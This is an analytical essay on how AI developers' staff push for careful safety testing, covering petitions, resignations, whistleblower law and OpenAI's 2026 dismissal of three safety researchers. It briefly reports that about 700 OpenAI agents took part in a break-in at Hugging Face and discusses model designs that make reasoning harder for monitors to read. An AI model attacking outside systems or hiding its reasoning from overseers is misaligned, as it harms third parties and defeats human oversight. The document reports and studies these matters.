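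None of this shows that anyone at Anthropic shirked. A low estimate in August could have come from hurried work, wishful thinking or weaker evidence. Two of the unreleased models that METR examined finished training in August or later, so the August report was based on less evidence. The definition was also new. Anthropic had clarified it in April and changed it again in July to exclude AI assistance that merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

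Anthropic had something to gain from a low estimate, because it delays a requirement for outside review. Once its models cross the threshold, the company must have an outside reviewer examine any Risk Report whose public version omits important information. There is no evidence that this incentive influenced anyone, but it is a good reason to have someone without a stake check the estimate.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made checking harder but said that publishing the details would have shown other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR's own staff disagreed about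 some points.

Punishing analysts for errors in the August report would probably do harm, because those who fear a sanction for every error will write vaguer reports that nobody can prove wrong. A manager could more fairly ask whether the analysts used the data they had and recorded their doubts. The 200 or more colleagues with the complete report can judge this.

### The White House deadlines

The White House accord of September 2026 may lead to more detailed standards. On December 3 the White House said that the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

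The companies must therefore choose their auditors at least a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts in December can check whether a company followed its own rules, but may have no common standard for judging whether those rules are good enough. Anthropic's yearly outside review is similarly limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

The accord has no penalties, so the government can't fine a company for missing a deadline. Missing one would still embarrass a company that made the promise in public, and it is easy to verify whether the company has a team or an auditor.

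The effect on individual engineers depends on what the January standards require. If they only require a safety team, a manager will know no more than before about who ran which test. If they require a company to name the person responsible for each mandatory test, keep full records and have someone outside the product team approve any exception in advance, a manager could see whether an engineer broke a rule and would find it harder to excuse the breach.

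## What AI developers' staff do to enforce safety, and what it costs them

The White House deadlines apply to companies, but employees can also put pressure on a developer. Between 2024 and 2026, AI developers' staff who were worried about careless testing objected inside their companies, criticised rivals with worse records, signed petitions, or resigned and explained why. In nearly every case that became public, they criticised a company or its leaders rather than an individual who had skipped a particular test.

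### Objecting inside the company

Outsiders seldom hear about an internal objection unless it fails. Carlini, a security researcher who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, wrote that getting research papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. Before leaving, he told Google colleagues how the leadership could better support security and privacy research. He kept the details private because he saw no compelling public interest in them. We therefore don't know whether anything improved for the people who stayed.

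Objecting is probably easier for senior staff than for a tester in their first year. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Even senior staff can't be sure what will happen to them if they object. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive after she opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI said it had fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Most of her former colleagues can't know who is right. If they suspect she was fired for objecting, they may be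 less willing to object themselves, even if OpenAI's account is true.

A survey could show how common that fear is, as Boeing's surveys of its delegated engineers did. No large AI developer appears to have published a survey of whether its staff would raise a safety concern, or what they think would happen to them if they did. Most of what is publicly known comes from people who resigned, and they are a skewed sample, because an engineer who complained about a test and saw the manager fix it has little reason to write about it publicly.

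### Criticising a rival: xAI and Grok 4

In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's safety testing. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He complained that nobody outside the company could tell whether xAI had done any safety training, and that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, by Al-Sibai, quotes both.

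This kind of criticism carries little risk for the critic. Barak and Marks didn't have to work with the people they criticised, and their employers had no commercial reason to object. But readers could easily discount what they said because they worked for rivals. Barak wrote that he had hesitated to post for that reason, and insisted that "it's not about competition". Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems with their own safety reports, which both had sometimes published after releasing the model. He thought xAI was worse because the others at least did some testing and wrote it up.

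xAI did not answer questions about the missing report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, an outside adviser to the company, denied that it had done no safety testing and said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

About five weeks later, xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which covered malicious use and loss of control. The timing suggests that the criticism had some effect, but xAI had other reasons to publish. It had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its risk assessments, and California was close to requiring such disclosures. By the end of December, xAI had also published its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with the California law.

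In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, ailabwatch criticized the quality of the risk policy that accompanied the first model card. To guard against a model pursuing its own aims, xAI required it to be dishonest less than half the time on one benchmark. ailabwatch thought this benchmark had almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A year later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) included much more on safety, such as a finding that the model complied with 0.73 percent of the harmful requests in a set of attempts to trick it, but the card's stated primary purpose is to explain what the model can do.

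Rivals can see whether a developer has published a safety report, but not whether a tester spent two weeks or an afternoon on the tests behind it. Public criticism therefore pushes developers to publish reports, the part of safety work that is easiest to do without much care. Grok 4 stayed on the market despite such criticism. In the race model of Han and colleagues, punishment works by slowing an unsafe firm down, and a few critical posts barely slowed Grok 4's developer.

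### A petition that chief executives could sign

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

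The number of signatures grew quickly. A copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day lists 1,134, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324. A post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* estimated what share of staff had signed by that first evening, using LinkedIn for the number of employees:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
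|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn includes anyone who lists the company as an employer, such as salespeople and lawyers, and the signatures were counted by searching the page for each company's name. OpenAI reportedly had only about 4,000 employees in 2025, which would make its share nearly 9 percent, though the company has probably grown since. Mowshowitz also noted that senior people signed at a much higher rate than others, and that staff of xAI, by then part of SpaceX, were conspicuously absent.

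Anthropic supported the petition, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough, and that it hoped to contribute to the tools for doing so. Google said only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society", according to Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

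The request was hardly a sanction against management, since a chief executive could sign it. It suited companies that were willing to slow down only if rivals did too, which is the position Anthropic described when it rewrote its safety policy. It also let staff raise the subject without accusing anyone they work with. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers, and others may have doubted that their company's public support would protect them.

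The petition probably helped to make pacing a respectable subject. In early September, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI laws called on developers to agree on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). But the Hugging Face attack alone would have drawn attention to pacing, so nobody can say how much the petition added. The petition did not directly address thin testing, because the tools the signatories requested would control how fast companies develop AI, not how carefully an engineer checks a model.

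Staff had already organised across companies that February, when more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's refusal to let its AI be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous warfare, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They publicly sided with a competitor while their own employers were negotiating with the Pentagon. On some questions, at least, these employees wanted to enforce the rules of their profession rather than those of their firm.

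### Leaving and explaining why

Four researchers who left leading developers in the second half of 2026 published their reasons:

| Person | Work | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Benton | Safety research at Anthropic | Joined METR |
| Josh Engels | Safety research at Google DeepMind | Joined METR |
| Jacob Coxon | Training research at Anthropic, earlier at OpenAI | Warned the public about the race |
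| David Robinson | Safety reports at OpenAI | Criticised OpenAI's culture in The Atlantic |

Coxon's post had the most views, at more than 115 million. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip oversight steps.

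In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) also blamed competition for pushing every leading company to invest too little in safety. He wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the risks of what they were building but felt trapped, because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped. According to The Indian Express' *'We need more time'* (2026), Engels enjoyed his job but left because he saw a "terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years. He also turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

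Robinson, who was closest to this work, helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches during his three and a half years there. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, The Indian Express reported. He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He traced the practice to a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, and wanted developers to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation specialists.

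If Robinson is right, an engineer at OpenAI could skip some checks in good conscience, believing that the company would fix whatever went wrong. Colleagues who shared that belief would have no reason to object. Robinson described a culture and gave examples of failures that were already public, but he did not describe anyone skipping a test, so we can't tell from his essay how often that happened or what managers did about it.

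OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It did this with GPT-6.1 Astra and with the training it paused after the Hugging Face attack. But the reply doesn't fully answer Robinson, because OpenAI paused that training in response to a failure, which is the pattern he criticised.

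Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment on Coxon's resignation. Four days after his post, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI development should slow down enough for safety work to catch up. Anthropic also committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, according to The Tribune's *DeepMind AI safety researcher Josh Engels resigns, warns of superintelligence risks*. This commitment is the most concrete change that followed the resignations, and it could make inadequate testing much easier to discover if evaluators can read the records as well as use the models. Amodei may have planned some or all of these steps before Coxon left, since he had already signed the petition in July.

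Some resignations had less to do with testing. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 because of its plans for advertising in ChatGPT.

### Why companies listen, and what they lose when someone leaves

Staff have leverage because companies struggle to replace them. Fortune (2025), citing a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, said that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost eleven to one. The Next Web (2026) reported that four senior people left Google within days in June 2026, and that Anthropic was recruiting heavily from DeepMind. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that companies are afraid their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, because that would make it harder to keep and hire people.

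A developer known for careless testing could therefore lose researchers, but only if enough of them care about how it tests. Researchers who change jobs for more stock put no pressure on any developer to test more carefully.

Safety specialists are especially hard to spare because there are so few of them. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Their scarcity strengthens their threats to leave, but it also makes their departures more damaging to safety.

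Suppose a team has three people who would object to a thin test, and each has a 30 percent chance of noticing one. The chance that at least one of them notices is about 66 percent. It falls to 51 percent if one leaves and to 30 percent if two leave. In the firm of 100 people, where a rival's approaching release lets an engineer gain 18 by shirking, the sanction needed to deter shirking rises from 27 to 35 after the first departure and to 60 after the second, so the second does more harm. The people who leave in protest probably would have objected most readily.

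Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. The departures may have raised public awareness, but they left OpenAI's remaining engineers with fewer colleagues who were likely to question a rushed test.

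According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought to change OpenAI's thinking, but found this next to impossible because of the company's pace. If he was right, his departure weakened enforcement at OpenAI less than the calculation suggests, because an objector doesn't deter much when nobody has time to listen.

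Benton and Engels offset part of the loss from their departures by joining METR, since a former insider knows which records to ask for and which explanations to doubt. But METR can't lower anyone's bonus, and its 2026 examination of Anthropic lasted about 11 weeks, while an employee is there all year.

### November 2023: pressure in support of management

OpenAI's staff used the threat of resignation most effectively to get their chief executive reinstated. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

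Safety processes were part of the dispute. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises a later article in The Atlantic, which reported that Altman had seemed to be trying to get around these processes to save time. The article also reported that the board had learned he had not been open about several matters, including a breach of the rules of a body that reviewed the safety of releases. By that account, the directors used their formal authority to dismiss Altman, the head of the company, and his staff reversed the decision.

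The signatories may have had reasons other than opposition to safety. The board had not told them about the breach, and many must have thought the board was destroying their company for no reason. They also had money at stake, because employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. More than nine in ten employees signed, so anyone who refused would have stood out. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed too.

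A board that wants to discipline an executive over safety would have to explain its reasons to the staff quickly and in detail. Otherwise employees may use their leverage, which safety campaigners often count on, to protect the executive. The more than 700 people behind the letter made their threat together, and it worked without any of them leaving. Robinson, Benton and Engels each acted alone and gave up their jobs.

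### What a critic stood to lose at OpenAI

Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, if they refused to sign an exit agreement. The agreement contained a lifetime promise not to disparage the company, and signatories could not tell anyone that the promise existed. Vox revealed the terms after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April, refused to sign. He said the equity was about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

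The threat was unusually powerful because OpenAI could keep making it after people had left. Former staff are often the best informed and have the least to fear from a manager.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and it released most former staff from the promise. Some doubt remained about whether they could sell their shares. The commentator Gwern wrote that as of July 2025 OpenAI could still bar former employees from selling. Being barred from selling shares in a private company can be almost as bad as losing them, because employees often depend on sales the company organises. The threat would largely disappear once the shares traded on a stock exchange.

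In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from other firms published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (described in beSpacific's *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now*). They asked developers to stop enforcing promises not to discuss risks, to set up an anonymous way to contact the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to tolerate public disclosure when other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the dangers they worried about were legal.

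Developers have most readily accepted the request about anonymous reports. Anthropic now lets staff send them to any of several recipients. The request that developers tolerate public disclosure remains the hardest to satisfy, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 suggests.

### How shares pull in two directions

Even without such threats, staff have a lot of money tied to the company. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, about six times Google's average before it went public, after adjusting for inflation (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Most employees may receive less, because a few very large awards can raise the average a lot.

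As with the employee who held $10 million of stock, shares can make staff favour either a careful test or an early release. Which they favour depends partly on when they can sell. Suppose an employee has $1.5 million in shares. Skipping a test gets a model out sooner, which raises the share price by 0.1 percent, or $1,500 for the employee. It also creates a 2 percent chance of a failure that wipes out a tenth of the company's value. For someone who keeps the shares, that risk costs $3,000 on average, so the test is worth doing. But if the failure is equally likely to happen at any time in the next five years and the employee sells after one, the employee bears only a fifth of the risk, or $600, and gains $900 on average if the team skips the test.

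The calculation assumes that buyers don't know about the skipped test. If they did, the share price would already reflect the danger. It also leaves out the harm to everyone else, which an employee may care about more than $900. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares in 2026, so many of their employees could soon be able to sell. A developer could get staff to think longer term by making them keep part of their shares for several years, including after they leave, as long as they wouldn't lose those shares for speaking out.

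Unvested shares mostly discourage people from resigning. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation, which made his warning more credible, although he still had equity in OpenAI. Few people can afford to leave before their shares vest, and those who can often already have shares in another company.

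Anthropic tries to deal with the problem when it hires. Its interviews include a question about putting the company's mission ahead of the future share price, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). Candidates can guess what the company wants to hear, so their answers are probably a weaker sign of their priorities than what they later do on the job when a test threatens to delay a launch.

### What the law protects

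Robinson's essay and Coxon's posts were public statements, and whistleblower laws rarely protect those. They mostly protect people who report to a manager or a public authority. The main rules and proposals for AI staff compare as follows:

| | California's SB 53 | European Union | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Bill introduced in May 2025, not law |
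| Who | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, and serious dangers to public safety, health or national security |
| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Employer or authorities; the public in limited cases | Federal authorities, Congress, or people inside the company |

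SB 53 is more useful against safety shirking than its emphasis on catastrophe suggests. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework requires 300 tests and the company knowingly releases a model after 90, a tester may be able to report a breach of the law without proving that anyone is in danger. If the company then punishes the tester, and the tester shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have done the same anyway. This rule would have helped the Boeing engineers who suspected an unwanted new assignment was a punishment.

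Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports. The updates should help with the lack of feedback that Boeing admitted to.

The main gap is in who is protected. A safety tester clearly is, but a contractor, or a product engineer who sees the tester skip 210 tests, may not be. An older California law protects other employees who report illegal conduct to the authorities or a superior. It could cover the product engineer if skipping the tests broke the framework, but not if the framework was vague enough to permit running only 90. A developer can therefore reduce what its staff can safely report by writing a looser framework.

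SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include outside assessors such as METR, so an employee who answers an assessor's questions too frankly must rely on the company's own policy for protection. The law can stop a developer from dismissing a tester who reported a breach, but it can't do much if colleagues shun the tester.

European rules cover more people, including a contractor who notices a shortcut. They can also protect someone who goes public, but generally only if earlier reports got no adequate response, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if reporting to the authorities would be futile or risk retaliation. The bigger problem is that an engineer who lives in San Francisco and works for a Californian company would probably struggle to use a European country's employment law against it, even when reporting a breach of European rules.

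The federal bill would come closest to providing the protections sought in the 2024 letter, because it covers serious dangers that break no law. It would also stop companies from using contracts to make staff give up their protection. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. For now, federal protection depends on what a person reports. For example, someone who tells the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company misled investors about its safety testing has some protection, but someone who reports only that the testing was poor may have none.

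Congress could also weaken existing state laws. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in 2026 that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents, according to Wiblin. He expected it to undo most of the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that the Illinois law goes further than California's and New York's by requiring outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

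If Congress removed California's requirement to follow a published framework, a tester could no longer report a skipped test as a violation and would have to show a catastrophic danger, which is much harder. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to keep objecting because he thought they could still change the company's position.

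## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

Coxon, Benton, Engels and Robinson chose when to leave their employers, but OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026. It did so after investigating how the three had handled sensitive information. The researchers say they did their jobs, which for two of them included talking to outside experts. OpenAI says they broke clear rules, and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. Neither side has published enough for an outsider to tell who is right.

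### The outside investigation

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, describes the terms. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked on contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI covered about $400,000 of computing. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

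OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions about the agents and to the period from June 26 to July 13. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. Because of the limited scope, the assessors could establish what the models had done, but not whether an employee had skipped a check that would have stopped them.

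Talking to staff improved the assessors' report. The assessors started with about 285 transcripts, asked how OpenAI had chosen them, and noted in their drafts what seemed to be missing. OpenAI invited the assessors back twice, the second time to work with a much fuller set, which METR thought greatly strengthened the report. If staff hadn't been able to explain where the first set came from, the assessors might have taken it for the whole record.

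### From a leak inquiry to three dismissals

Developers can check on many current models by reading the chain of thought, the notes a model writes while it works on a problem. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs for models that would reason longer and write less down. Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal that companies avoid these designs.

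Balesni took up the idea inside OpenAI. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, he posted a link to Greenblatt's draft in an internal Slack channel whose members included Pachocki, the chief scientist. By August he and others had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then showed Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

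On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with an outside researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies having been a source for The Information. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

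Altman had promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI had signed the White House accord two days before the dismissals. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing that. The timing looks bad, but a company can promise evaluators access without letting each employee decide what to show them, and at least some of the contacts in question took place before the promise.

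### Two accounts

On October 8 the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. OpenAI answered the next day in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints in full. Together with what each side told reporters, the two documents give these accounts:

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
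|---|---|---|
| Was the contact with outsiders allowed? | Yes. It was part of their jobs, followed the norms of the time, and was coordinated with directors and executives | They broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" |
| What reason did OpenAI give them? | Korbak: how he communicated with METR. Balesni: talking too much to safety organisations. Wang: opening an executive's email | Repeated violations, and a breach of trust that went beyond the matters in their letter |
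| Did they leak secrets? | All three deny it | They mishandled sensitive information; OpenAI has given no details |
| Did their safety concerns play a part? | Korbak and Balesni believe so | No |

It is undisputed that Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR investigation, that some Signal messages were set to disappear, and that Wang could still open an executive's inbox that she had once needed for recruiting.

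Neither side has published evidence for most of its other claims. OpenAI has not released the policies, the findings of its inquiry or any evidence of the further breach. Its first statement referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports. The researchers have not published the authorisation that Balesni describes or their exchanges with directors and executives. They say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. The messages that have disappeared can't be used to establish whether the researchers did anything wrong.

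The reason for Wang's dismissal is the least clear of the three. She says she asked OpenAI's IT staff almost a year earlier to remove her access to the inbox, and opened a sensitive email by mistake in September. She says she told the executive immediately and never shared the email's contents. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, but she did not say what the problem was.

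Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job" (Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026), but someone with that job can still use a forbidden channel or say too much. He says he communicated with Greenblatt on both Slack and Signal. OpenAI says nobody had approved Signal, although this was not its only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

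Managers can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who annoy them. The researchers' suspicion would be stronger if other OpenAI employees had discussed work on Signal and kept their jobs, and weaker if similar conduct had also led OpenAI to dismiss people with no history of criticizing the company. OpenAI has not released either kind of information.

### Who decided whether an assessor was an insider

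OpenAI had invited Greenblatt to study what its agents did in July, but not the design of its next model. In August he was reading unredacted transcripts at the company's offices, and Korbak could reach him on its internal Slack. But Greenblatt worked for a different organisation and was campaigning for limits on how companies design their models.

METR had long been in a similar position. METR (2026) noted that it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

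A rule about what employees may discuss is harder to follow than a rule about whom they may talk to. Korbak had to consider both whether Greenblatt was cleared and whether each answer stayed within the inquiry. The permitted and forbidden subjects overlapped, so an employee explaining why an agent had reasoned in a certain way could quickly stray into a forbidden one. OpenAI regarded even the agents' written reasoning as partly secret. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of it word for word, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version.

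Several people at OpenAI also had some say over what outsiders could learn. Amelia (Mia) Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Balesni says he kept his managers informed and had support from directors and executives. The security team then judged the result. A researcher whom a director encourages to seek an agreement between companies could reasonably conclude that he may discuss it with outsiders, while a security officer could reasonably conclude that support for the project doesn't cover every conversation about it. In such conflicts, two groups with authority over the same employee punish opposite behavior.

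The two sides differ most on whether the staff knew the rule beforehand. OpenAI says its policies are clear. The researchers wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was working out its procedures as it went along. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, they asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A policy could be clear about sending trade secrets to a stranger and still leave doubt about sharing information with an assessor who works in the company's offices.

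### The case for strict secrecy

A new model design can be very valuable to a rival, and a company can't undo a leak. Assessors add to the risk because one organisation may work with several competitors, as METR does with Anthropic and OpenAI. AI companies fear that evaluators' staff could take secrets to a rival, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had another reason to worry, because police had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

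Secrecy can also serve safety. After the article in The Information, Pachocki worried publicly about setting off a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If a technique makes a model stronger and its reasoning harder to read, every rival that learns the details has a reason to copy it. But companies can't agree to avoid a type of design if nobody is allowed to describe it. Balesni says he circulated the proposal without the secrets, which seems sensible if he judged correctly what was secret.

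Assessors could also lose access because of leaks. A developer that believed an assessor had leaked its designs would be much harder to persuade to grant access again. METR admitted that while writing its August report, it knew companies might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced its wording and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions.

These are strong arguments for a strict rule, but they give a company no reason to leave the rule unclear.

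### Whom an unclear rule deters

Suppose an engineer would gain 5 units of satisfaction from telling an assessor that a set of test results is incomplete, and would lose 100 units if fired. If the rule plainly allows the conversation, the engineer speaks up. If the engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company will later call it a violation and fire them, the expected loss is 10 units, which is more than the gain, so the engineer keeps quiet.

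Suppose another employee would gain the same 5 units from passing a secret to a reporter, and can hide it well enough that the risk of dismissal is only 2 percent. The expected loss is 2 units, so that employee goes ahead. The unclear rule has deterred the person who would have spoken openly, but not the leaker. Careful people are easier to deter because they leave records and worry about the terms of a policy.

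Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and lost his job anyway. If so, asking permission first may not protect a careful engineer. OpenAI might answer that he did something the permission did not cover, but his former colleagues can't judge that because the company has not said what he did.

An unexplained dismissal discourages more than the conduct that led to it. If OpenAI had said it dismissed someone for sending a model's design to an outsider, other employees would know not to send designs. Without an explanation, some may avoid assessors altogether. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and it may have legal reasons to do so, but it could still publish the rule with some invented examples.

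OpenAI also says it will remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If employees believe that, the engineer's 10 percent should be much lower. But the three researchers say they also acted in good faith, and colleagues who believe them will be less reassured.

Assessors lose a lot of information when staff become cautious. METR's team spoke with nine researchers. If each had a 20 percent chance of mentioning a gap in the data, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one did. If fear cut each person's chance to 10 percent, the figure would fall to 61 percent. The 20 and 10 percent figures are invented to illustrate how an assessment can get noticeably worse even when everyone attends the interview and nobody lies.

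### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, relied on one person with knowledge of the matter and could not establish what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman five months earlier. That led to suspicions of another motive, but The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that neither OpenAI nor Altman had explicitly commented.

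Aschenbrenner gave his side that June, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* discusses it. Aschenbrenner said he was reprimanded for warning directors about weak security. By his account, OpenAI then dismissed him over a document about preparing for advanced AI that he had shown to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had first removed anything sensitive and that sharing documents this way was normal at the company. OpenAI has said that his concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

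Balesni's account closely resembles Aschenbrenner's. In both, an outsider read an edited document, and the researcher said the company's norms allowed this. Korbak's account differs because OpenAI had appointed him to deal with the outsiders. Unlike the researchers dismissed in 2026, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him exactly which act it had fired him for. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may have been less willing to be specific in 2026 because its explanation to Aschenbrenner had made the company look worse.

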